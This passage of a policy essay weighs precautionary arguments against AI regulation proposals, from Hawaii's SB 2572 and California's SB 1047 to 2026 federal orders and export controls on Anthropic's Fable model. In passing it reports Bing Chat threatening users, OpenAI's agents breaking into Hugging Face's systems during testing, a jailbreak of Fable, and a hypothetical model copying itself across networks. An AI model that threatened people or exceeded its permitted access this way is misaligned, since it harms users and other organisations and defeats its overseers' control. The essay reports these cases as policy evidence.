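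Taleb and colleagues use this test to separate two technologies that critics of precaution often mention together. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because its dangers are well studied and an accident does mostly local harm. This removes one of Sunstein's main examples from the principle's scope, at least until nuclear power grows very large. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and almost everyone eats them.

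The paper does not discuss AI, but its test is easy to apply. A program that misreads X-rays in one hospital does local harm. A model that helped someone make a contagious virus, or that copied itself across many networks, could do harm that spreads.

The test's weakness is that a technology can fail it whenever harm could spread, even if the analyst knows of no way the harm would end in ruin. Taleb and colleagues write of "unknown downsides" in modified crops, and add that a lack of observed harm proves little until a technology has a very long history. Almost any widely used new technology could fail on these terms, so a critic may reasonably want stronger grounds for stopping frontier AI.

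### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

Stephen Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle supports precautions against the worst outcome only if nobody can give reliable probabilities, people would lose little that they care about by being cautious, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the threat is realistic. Human extinction is obviously unacceptable, but whether the other three requirements are met is open to dispute.

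The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest of Gardiner's conditions to establish. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these beliefs against. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who are among the best-known sceptics, agree. They titled a July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and in their book *AI Snake Oil*, published the same year, they write, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." They mean this as an objection to restrictive policies, but it also supports Gardiner's condition that reliable probabilities be lacking.

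The hardest requirement to meet is that people lose little by being cautious. Sunstein expects extraordinary gains from AI in health, safety and wealth, and few people would be indifferent to them. Someone healthy and comfortable might give up a better model without much regret, but a patient with an incurable disease might not.

Supporters can come closer to satisfying Gardiner's principle by proposing less restrictive rules. If a rule delays one new model for a few months while older models stay on sale, people temporarily lose only the improvement. Reporting duties are a smaller burden still. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Gardiner's principle therefore gives strong support to reporting duties, some support to short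 delays, and very little to a rule that might keep frontier models off the market for decades.

Whether the threat is realistic depends on which threat people mean. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the threshold at a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology they cannot be confident humanity would survive. A commenter replies that current language models lack abilities a general intelligence would need, so progress with them is no evidence that such a technology is close. Applying the 1 per cent threshold also requires the kind of probability that, under the first requirement, nobody has.

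A supporter can avoid the number by pointing to what models have already done. According to Winter and Bullock, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. That makes a very damaging cyberattack a realistic threat. But people could probably recover from most cyberattacks, so the ruin argument does not cover them. Extinction would be ruin, but the argument that AI could cause it relies on predictions about systems more capable than today's. A biological attack may fall between the two. Because the evidence is less direct for more severe outcomes, a supporter who wants to use both Taleb's argument and Gardiner's has to find a threat severe enough for the first and realistic enough for the second.

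### Waiting for evidence of harm

Many opponents of AI legislation say they would support it if there were better evidence. In 2024 members of Congress from California argued against SB 1047, the state's bill on frontier model safety, partly because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. A group of seventeen researchers wrote that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

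Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard can prevent people from gathering the evidence it requires. Developers hold most of the information about their models and have reasons to keep it private. Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft released in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Legislators who wait for proof of danger before requiring such reports may not get it, because the company can keep it private.

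Companies may avoid putting risks in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault can help an opposing lawyer win a case. A duty to document risks would change this incentive, especially if courts could compare one developer's records with another's.

The available evidence is also skewed towards dangers that researchers can measure and that have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. But nine successes could rule out only a very high failure rate. A shuttle that failed on 28 per cent of its flights would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing nine in a row (0.72⁹).

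Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of their products. They note that five of the seventeen researchers had commercial ties to AI that their article did not disclose. These ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not show that its standard of evidence is wrong. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp.

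Casper and colleagues base their conclusion on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue against postponing process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and usually cost little. They list fifteen, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

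A proof-of-safety rule is substantive because it stops a developer from training or releasing a model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is therefore a good answer to people who oppose every AI law for lack of evidence, but only a partial answer to people who support reporting duties and oppose a proof-of-safety rule. Supporters of the rule could add that developers would produce evidence fastest if they could not release a model without it. That is probably true, but blocking releases until the evidence exists is a drawback that reporting duties avoid.

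### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues base a government's legal duty to regulate AI partly on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to a state's duty of due diligence. It held that the duty applies where scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

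That case was about mining the seabed, and lawyers disagree about whether the principle applies beyond the environment. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and food safety, and to European courts that have applied it to public health. But they also cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel finding that the principle's status in general international law was still disputed.

They therefore add a second source, the human right to life. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but a state must also protect people from threats that others create. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", including ones that never lead to a death. In a case against Australia, it considered the danger from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. A state can also be responsible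 for harm abroad that originates on its territory, which matters because most frontier developers are based in a handful of countries.

The argument is weakest where it moves from these cases to AI. The committee endorsed a precautionary approach to climate change and environmental damage, where the physical causes are fairly well understood. In a policing case, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to life, a test that an uncertain future catastrophe would fail. Druzin and colleagues think the law has moved beyond this narrower test. They may be right, but none of the rulings they rely on was about AI.

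Even if the duty exists, it does not amount to a proof-of-safety rule. Druzin and colleagues would like developers to bear the burden of proof, because developers have the information and many risks can be dealt with only at the design stage. They concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. A government could probably satisfy the duty with risk assessments, supervision and cooperation with other states.

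### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can be dangerous. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk and warns that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI could make things much worse. Resilience here includes making society harder to damage as well as quicker to recover, which is Wildavsky's sense of the word. *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, Understanding AI's summary of their book, gives the examples of regulating laboratories that synthesise viruses and keeping power plants disconnected from the internet.

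They developed the argument in a June 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which answers the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks that AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary rules about what companies may release. The essay calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. A licensing law that Congress passed in the ordinary way would have the first feature and often the second, but not the third.

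AI as Normal Technology argues that, in practice, restriction would gain little time. It draws the same contrast with nuclear weapons as Thierer, and adds that even limiting the spread of those weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. It estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so a government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict models with public weights, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It asks supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

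The request is reasonable, but the essay also says that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare, which is why a few months might matter. A hospital or power company cannot repair its software before it knows about the flaw. On this view, a short gate before release and investment in resilience work together, and the gate is more useful if defenders use the time to prepare.

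Taleb and colleagues would welcome some of these measures too. One of the two policies they recommend is building barriers that stop a shock from spreading, so that people can experiment freely behind them. Disconnecting a power plant from the internet creates such a barrier. The two sides disagree about threats for which no adequate barrier exists. Resilience requires that someone survive to recover, and Narayanan and Kapoor's examples protect against particular attacks that people can already foresee.

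Doubt about the forecasts can also support precaution over resilience. Taleb and colleagues argue that the less people trust their models of a danger, the more careful they should be. Suppose a technology's effect on society follows a bell curve centred on zero, and any result below −3 means ruin. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1, the chance of ruin is about 0.13 per cent. If greater uncertainty doubles the standard deviation to 2, the chance of ruin rises to 6.7 per cent, roughly fifty times as high. The chance of an equally extreme success rises by just as much, but ruin would prevent anyone from enjoying later successes.

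This argument works only if greater uncertainty widens the range in both directions. Uncertainty about how bad AI could be is a reason for caution, but a sceptic might say that the forecasts of catastrophe are mistaken. If so, correcting them would narrow the range, and evidence that AI cannot be very bad is not a reason for caution.

### If AI could prevent a catastrophe

Critics also say that holding AI back might itself lead to ruin. Winter and Bullock accept that the argument from infinite harm is sound in theory, but they doubt that AI's risks are "more infinite" than its benefits, since a powerful system might help prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that if democracies stopped building such systems, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue, so the overall danger might not fall.

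Supporters of genetically modified crops made a similar claim, that the crops would prevent famine. Taleb and colleagues compared this to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. The comparison works when the benefit is relief from poverty, which people can survive and escape by other means, but not when the benefit is a lower chance of extinction, because refusing the gamble then also risks ruin.

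Whether developing advanced AI improves the chance of survival can depend on the time horizon. Suppose that without advanced AI, war and pandemics carry a 0.2 per cent chance of ruin every year. Advanced AI would halve this, but developing it now carries a one-off 5 per cent chance of ruin. The chance of surviving a century is then 82 per cent without AI (0.998¹⁰⁰) and 86 per cent with it (0.95 × 0.999¹⁰⁰). Over twenty years, however, it is 96 per cent without AI and 93 per cent with it, because the danger from AI comes at once and the protection builds up slowly.

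If developers wait ten years and research in the meantime cuts the danger from 5 per cent to 2.5, the chance of surviving the century rises to 87 per cent, the highest of the three cases. Waiting is better than immediate development only if research brings the danger below about 4 per cent.

The ruin argument therefore favours whichever course gives the best chance of long-run survival, which is not always holding AI back. The best course depends on how dangerous the world already is and how much safer AI would become during a delay. Taleb and colleagues also reply that people should prefer simple remedies to new technologies with unknown side effects. Better vaccines and stricter laboratories, for example, might reduce the risk of a pandemic without advanced AI. A critic who relies on AI's protective value has to show that AI would do much more than these measures could.

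### Keeping both options open

*Radical Optionality* proposes a way to avoid choosing between restriction and permission too early. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend freely on building the capacity to regulate well later. They start from the premise that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that its future capabilities are deeply uncertain. They also think that some oversight of a technology with such military importance is inevitable, and that building a competent regulator takes years.

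They reject both older positions. They argue that a strict precautionary principle would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, because every revolutionary technology creates risks. Against Thierer, they say that leaving everything to the market makes sense only for someone who doubts that AI will become very powerful, since nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

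Their programme includes reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights, public funding for tests, and higher pay for government experts. They think these measures would be worth almost any amount of money, even with a 95 per cent chance of wasting it, given what is at stake. They leave out wider emergency powers, because a government could use them against its critics.

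Most of this overlaps with the process rules of Casper and colleagues, and with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that reducing uncertainty should be a major aim of policy. People who disagree so much about the danger still want many of the same measures. A supporter of a proof-of-safety rule could accept the whole list and still think it insufficient.

Winter and Bullock want governments to act once the need for regulation becomes clear, but the main difficulty is that governments may not act in time. Winter and Bullock themselves say that institutions often recognise exponential change too late, and that Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023. If a dangerous model appeared, an agency might understand the problem but have no legal power to stop the release. Waiting can also close off options, for instance if a developer publishes a model's weights in the meantime.

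A conditional rule, which the essay mentions, would help. Legislators pass such a rule in advance, and it takes effect only when a specified event occurs. A proof-of-safety duty could take this form, applying, for instance, only after independent testers had found that some model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers would be free of the duty until then, and the government would not have to pass a law during an emergency. Legislators would still need to choose a trigger that operated before the catastrophe and that developers could not easily avoid.

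### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

Supporters of precaution say the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that the dangers are no longer speculative. In 2024, the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 could say there was little evidence of serious harm from advanced models. Two years later, agents controlled by a leading developer had attacked another company's real systems.

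The break-in also weakens part of the case for resilience. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published a month earlier, objects to restricting developers for harm that malicious users cause. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself was running the agents, rather than a malicious user, so a rule about how it tested them would have applied to the party responsible.

Supporters of permissionless innovation can describe the same events as trial and error. The harm was limited, people found out about it, and OpenAI added safeguards before it resumed the training it had paused. The failures of its long-task model had also led to better tests. These were the kind of small doses of the unknown that Wildavsky wanted people to learn from.

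Both readings describe what happened accurately, but neither is enough to support its advocates' conclusions. A break-in is much less serious than a catastrophe, and it provides no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A handful of corrected errors is also poor evidence that people will be able to correct the next one. Engineers relied on *Challenger*'s nine successful flights, and the shuttle was destroyed on its tenth. The optimistic reading also assumes that milder failures will give warning of serious ones. That may be true of monitoring failures, but a model capable of helping with a biological weapon might give no such warning, because its first serious misuse could be the catastrophe.

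OpenAI also made the correction voluntarily. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risk, and a developer under more commercial pressure might have fixed the immediate fault and carried on. This supports compulsory incident reports and a regulator with the power to order a pause, both of which leave developers free until something goes wrong.

The break-in is a weaker argument for requiring proof of safety at release, because the agents did their damage during a test. A rule that applied only when a developer offered a model to customers would not have prevented it. The law would have to set conditions for training and internal testing to cover such cases, and those conditions could not require proof from tests the developer had not yet run.

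## The arguments tested on United States proposals, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 a Hawaii senator introduced a bill that would have written a strong precautionary principle for AI into state law. Most later American proposals were milder, but critics used many of the same arguments against them. Whether an argument fits a proposal depends on what the developer would have had to show and what would have happened if it could not.

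### Hawaii's "affirmative proof"

Hawaii's Senate Bill 2572, the *Hawaii Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act* (2024), would have created a state office to regulate AI "in accordance with the precautionary principle". Under the bill's definition of the principle, the government must take preventive action in the face of uncertainty, and anyone who wants to undertake an innovation must show that it "does not cause harm". The government must also regulate whenever an activity poses a "substantial possible risk" to people or nature, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative".

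Sunstein used the same phrase about speculative evidence in 2003 to define the principle he was attacking, and Sachs objected that few people held that version. The Hawaii bill is a counterexample. Its definition is only slightly milder than Sunstein's, because the possible risk must be "substantial" and the bill does not require the government to ignore the cost of regulation.

Sunstein's charge that the principle forbids every option does not apply to this bill, however, because only innovators would have borne the burden of proof. The new office could have issued a regulation without first showing that it was harmless. His demand to count the risks on both sides applies much better, because the bill would have covered almost every kind of AI. In *Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock* (2024), Hawaii's chief information officer opposed the bill, warning that it could stop many low-risk uses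 that the state government, businesses and residents already relied on. The trade association TechNet gave spam filters and product recommendations as examples.

The bill mentions open letters from 2023 about existential risk, but its main duty also applied to systems that could not cause a catastrophe. The arguments from ruin and irreversible harm therefore support regulating only a small part of what the bill would have covered.

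The bill was also unclear about whether the state had to approve a product before release. The key section is headed "prior written approval required", but its text only forbids people to deploy an AI product "without submitting to the office affirmative proof establishing the product's safety". Read literally, this would have let a developer file its proof and release the product the same day. The bill did not define "safe", although it gave developers of riskier products a "higher burden of proof".

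Hawaii's attorney general proposed amendments to fix these problems. The amendments would have required written approval from the office and defined "safe" as a determination that considers the levels of risk and harm and the potential benefits. With those changes, the bill would have worked much like drug approval, in which a product can be approved despite known dangers.

*AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, used Wildavsky's argument against "trial without error" to criticize the bill. It objected that developers would have to prove that a product would never harm anyone. This is a fair reading of the bill's definition, which has no acceptable level of harm. But the bill also directed the office to take a "risk-based approach" and to balance innovation against safety. The attorney general's amendments would have greatly weakened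 Wildavsky's argument.

State officials had more practical objections. The department that was supposed to house the new office said it lacked the expertise and suggested Murdock's agency instead. Murdock thought there were too few qualified experts to staff the office and that developers might have to update their filings every day. He preferred to make companies submit their internal controls for review and to hold anyone who distributed a harmful AI product strictly liable, which Wildavsky would have opposed.

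Both Senate committees deferred the bill on 15 February 2024, the day of the hearing, according to Plural Policy's *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A House committee decided that a new office might be "premature" and amended the companion bill to propose a working group instead, but that bill also died. The senator, Mike Gabbard, tried again in 2026 with a new bill. LegiList's *SB 2923* (2026) lists its latest action as a referral to committee on 30 January. Hawaii's governor signed a different AI bill that July, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026).

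### SB 1047 before amendment

California's SB 1047 applied to far fewer models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version of March 2024, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and models likely to perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made it significantly easier to cause certain disasters, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks doing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer had to certify its determination under penalty of perjury.

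ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that developers would have to predict a model's performance before training it. The think tank quoted a leading paper on frontier regulation, which said that researchers were unsure even of existing systems' capabilities. This is a good objection to requiring proof of safety before training, but the bill did not require such proof. A developer that could not make that prediction could still train the model if it protected the model from theft, built in a shutdown mechanism, and followed a written safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model for hazardous capabilities.

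The determination therefore exempted developers from these duties. A developer that did not qualify could not train or release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, but it did not have to rule out harm. The first premise of the argument that a proof-of-safety rule amounts to a ban is false here, because the bill did not bar a model whose developer could not prove it safe.

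Legislators later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The amended text on LegiPlex required the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, rather than to reasonably exclude the possibility of one. An Assembly committee then proposed removing the exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, argued that its removal made the bill more costly without improving safety. The exemption was the part of the bill that most resembled proof of safety, and it had reduced the bill's burden by letting a developer with a large but clearly harmless model avoid most of the duties.

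Reason quoted Thierer as saying that SB 1047 would create a Frontier Model Division with "sweeping powers to regulate advanced AI systems". According to the Senate committee, the division would have reviewed developers' certificates, issued guidance, accredited private certifiers and advised the attorney general on possible violations. None of its listed duties involved approving or refusing a model. Thierer's argument against requiring innovators to ask permission therefore did not apply to the bill, although he could still object to the cost of compliance.

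Reason also claimed that a developer could face criminal penalties if somebody misused its model. The committee's analysis lists civil remedies for harm, such as damages and court orders, and the criminal risk it mentions is perjury in the safety certificate. Reason made a better point by quoting the researcher Jeremy Howard, who compared a model to a word processor because the maker of either cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm. Howard argued that if the law made developers responsible for all misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose models. How far his argument applies to SB 1047 depends on how much care the bill required.

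### The final bill and the veto

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, as passed in August, required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than to prevent all misuse. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. It covered new models only if training them took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It no longer covered cheaper models with similar performance, which largely addressed the fear that small developers would soon fall under the bill.

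Before release, a developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. But it did not need the government to approve its assessment before release. The developer had to submit a statement of compliance within 30 days after release, and outside auditors would check its compliance once a year from 2026.

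The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The plaintiff in an ordinary civil case has the burden of proof, so California would have had to show that the developer had released a model with an unreasonable risk. Under a proof-of-safety rule, the developer would have to show that the model was safe. The bill was still partly ex ante, because it required precautions before training and before release.

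The financial penalties mostly applied after harm had occurred. For a violation that caused injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum first penalty would be $10 million, much less than the $500 million of damage that the bill used to define some critical harms, though the attorney general could also seek damages.

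California's governor, Newsom (2024), rejected the bill on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, but he supported safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. On this point he was closer to the weak precautionary principle than to Thierer.

His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He said smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the public could get a false sense of security. This complaint about false clearances would justify a broader law, or one based on what models can do, but it is not a reason to leave the largest models unregulated.

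Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. The exemption that legislators had removed might have reduced these unnecessary burdens on safe uses by sparing large models that were not dangerous. But the setting matters much less for a model that can help make a weapon, because someone could misuse it from a home computer, where a rule for hospitals or power stations would not apply.

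Newsom also wanted regulation to follow from "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues argue that a government that waits for such evidence may need to make companies produce it. SB 1047 would have done this by requiring testing records, audits and incident reports. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. This understates the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but it describes much of the rest.

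Newsom's veto led to a year of rethinking and a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the law could be a model for other states and Congress. In testimony to a House subcommittee that September, Thierer (2025) still asked Congress to act promptly on a national framework for AI.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

The federal debate changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic found that its Mythos model could exploit software weaknesses across the economy. In early May, Hassett said on television that models should reach the public once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to thesynthesisai's *The Vetting* (2026). Taken literally, that is a proof-of-safety rule. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* notes that Michael Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, had already proposed mandatory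 review.

The White House's draft executive order was very different. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked version under which developers could choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for 90 days before launch. The draft ruled out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The arguments against making developers prove safety did not apply to it, since a developer could decline and release its model anyway.

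President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony shortly beforehand. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. According to the Washington Post, which Görgen cites, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to him in the hours before. Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, had told a White House official that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

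Trump's objection does not fit the draft's text, since a voluntary scheme cannot block a company that refuses to join. Sacks's worry is harder to dismiss because it concerns what officials might do once they had the tests and the staff, and a disclaimer in an executive order cannot settle that permanently.

Görgen criticised the comparison with drug approval because the draft lacked the public accountability that makes a power to refuse models tolerable. Congress created the FDA, which works under public rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Under the draft, the National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations. People who feared an "FDA for AI" were instead attacking the power to refuse models, which the draft did not grant.

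### The June order

Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes. One added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies had to consult. The other reduced the time the government had access to a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

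The length of such a period matters even in a voluntary scheme. In the earlier invented example, a model had a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, a month of testing cost about $0.74 billion in lost benefits, and the test caught 80 per cent of dangerous models. Two extra months would then be worth their cost if they raised the share caught by about 7.5 percentage points. This assumes the developer would hold back a model that failed, which the order did not require.

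The order gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified method for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide which models the order covered, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order kept the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. RealClearMarkets' *A Safety Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) criticized the order for specifying neither the covered models nor the criteria for judging them. Some delay was reasonable, because the agencies needed time to develop the tests. But because the method would be classified, developers and the public might not learn the criteria even after the agencies had finished.

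On the day of the signing, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned, in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), that reviews using classified benchmarks could turn into "de facto gatekeeping". In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also thought the order had set up much of what a mandatory system would need, but it approved of this and regretted that the government would not make the reviews binding.

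### How Fable left the market

Stout's warning was tested within weeks. In a July essay, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that the White House invoked export controls after Anthropic widened access to Mythos and another model, Fable. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said this was so hard to enforce that it had no choice but to shut the models down.

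Anthropic also said it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe. Another company then reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Londoño, the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic negotiated privately with the White House, and Fable returned on 30 June with tighter safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

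The government restricted Fable more than a month before the agencies' deadline for deciding which models the June order covered. It acted under a separate power, so the order's clause disclaiming licensing did not protect Anthropic.

The table compares these measures with the earlier state bills.

| Measure | Models covered | What the developer had to do | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii SB 2572, 2024 | All AI products | Submit "affirmative proof" of safety | It could not deploy the product |
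| SB 1047, March 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Certify that the model had no hazardous capability | It had to adopt safeguards, and could proceed unless an unreasonable risk remained |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Take reasonable care, test and report | The state could sue |
| June 2026 order | Models above a classified threshold | Nothing, as participation was voluntary | It could still release the model |
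| Export controls, June 2026 | Fable and Mythos | Keep foreign nationals from using the models | It had to shut the models down |

Only the Hawaii bill would clearly have required developers to prove safety, and it failed. Yet the export controls kept a frontier model off the market even though no law required its developer to prove it was safe.

### Unwritten standards

Londoño concludes that the White House has created a "licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's June essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same charge and adds that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence.

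They are right that the government had shown it could keep a model off the market without publishing a standard, but two restricted models do not show that it reviewed every release. Londoño also claims that the Fable case shows companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests. But by his own account, Anthropic had cooperated with testing and the government still restricted its model. The case is better evidence that a company could pass the government's tests and still lose access to the market.

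Opponents of approval can use the episode to argue that officials will abuse any power over releases. Londoño expects a formal licensing agency to favour established companies and punish those that politicians dislike. He also accuses the FDA of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons. The danger may be greater with AI because models produce text, so a government could call a model unsafe when it really objected to the opinions in its output.

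But most of his complaints are about missing rules. He objects that companies had no public standard to meet, that the government published no reasons, and that Anthropic had no proper way to appeal. He concedes that an approval system set up by Congress would do better on all three points, and asks Congress to create a "statutorily bound regime" limited to significant risks. Such a regime would not have to make developers prove safety, since Congress could instead require the government to show that a model was dangerous before restricting it.

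The episode therefore weakens the case for having no legislation more than it weakens the case for approval under written rules. Without a statute, officials could still stop a release using powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. Nobody would then know who has the burden of proof, how much evidence is enough, or how long a decision may take. Even under a bad licensing law, courts could at least check decisions against the law's terms.

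But a licensing law would not solve the problem by itself. If Congress left the export-control powers unchanged, a developer could win a licence and then lose access to its customers the way Anthropic did. The law would also have to limit the use of those powers against licensed models. For instance, it could let officials suspend a licence for a few days in an emergency, then require them to justify the suspension to a judge.

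The government may have had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a jailbreak before Anthropic had fixed it could have helped attackers. But it could have published the standard a model must meet without revealing the jailbreak, and let a judge examine the evidence in private. It did neither, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction prevented serious harm or was a false refusal, and they learned little that would help them judge the next model.

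### Positions by the autumn

Supporters of mandatory review thought the voluntary order did not go far enough. In remarks reproduced in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, Representative Lori Trahan pointed out that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. She wanted the largest companies to be legally accountable for their safety commitments. In August the think tank Third Way called for mandatory vetting.

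Some critics of regulation had also changed their positions. The policy writer Dean Ball attacked the original SB 1047 in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, but by 2026 he opposed both licensing and laissez-faire. Londoño's call for a statute is another sign that people can reject FDA-style approval without relying on the market alone.

The White House continued to prefer voluntary agreements. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that Trump and six technology leaders had signed an accord on 29 September. The accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is close to the soft law that Thierer recommends, and it did not require companies to prove a model safe before releasing it.

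A later essay from the Cato Institute complained that the industry's commitments had become more detailed while the government's powers remained undefined. No agency was clearly responsible for judging whether companies had kept their promises, and no threshold defined a breach. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, had said that the government would probably reimpose export controls on a company that did not "cooperate".

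If officials carry out that threat, the accord will be voluntary in name only. It will also lose the flexibility of soft law, because companies cannot freely revise a commitment if they might lose the right to sell their models by leaving it. Companies would also find it hard to comply, because Michael's condition was cooperation with the government, which no published test can measure.
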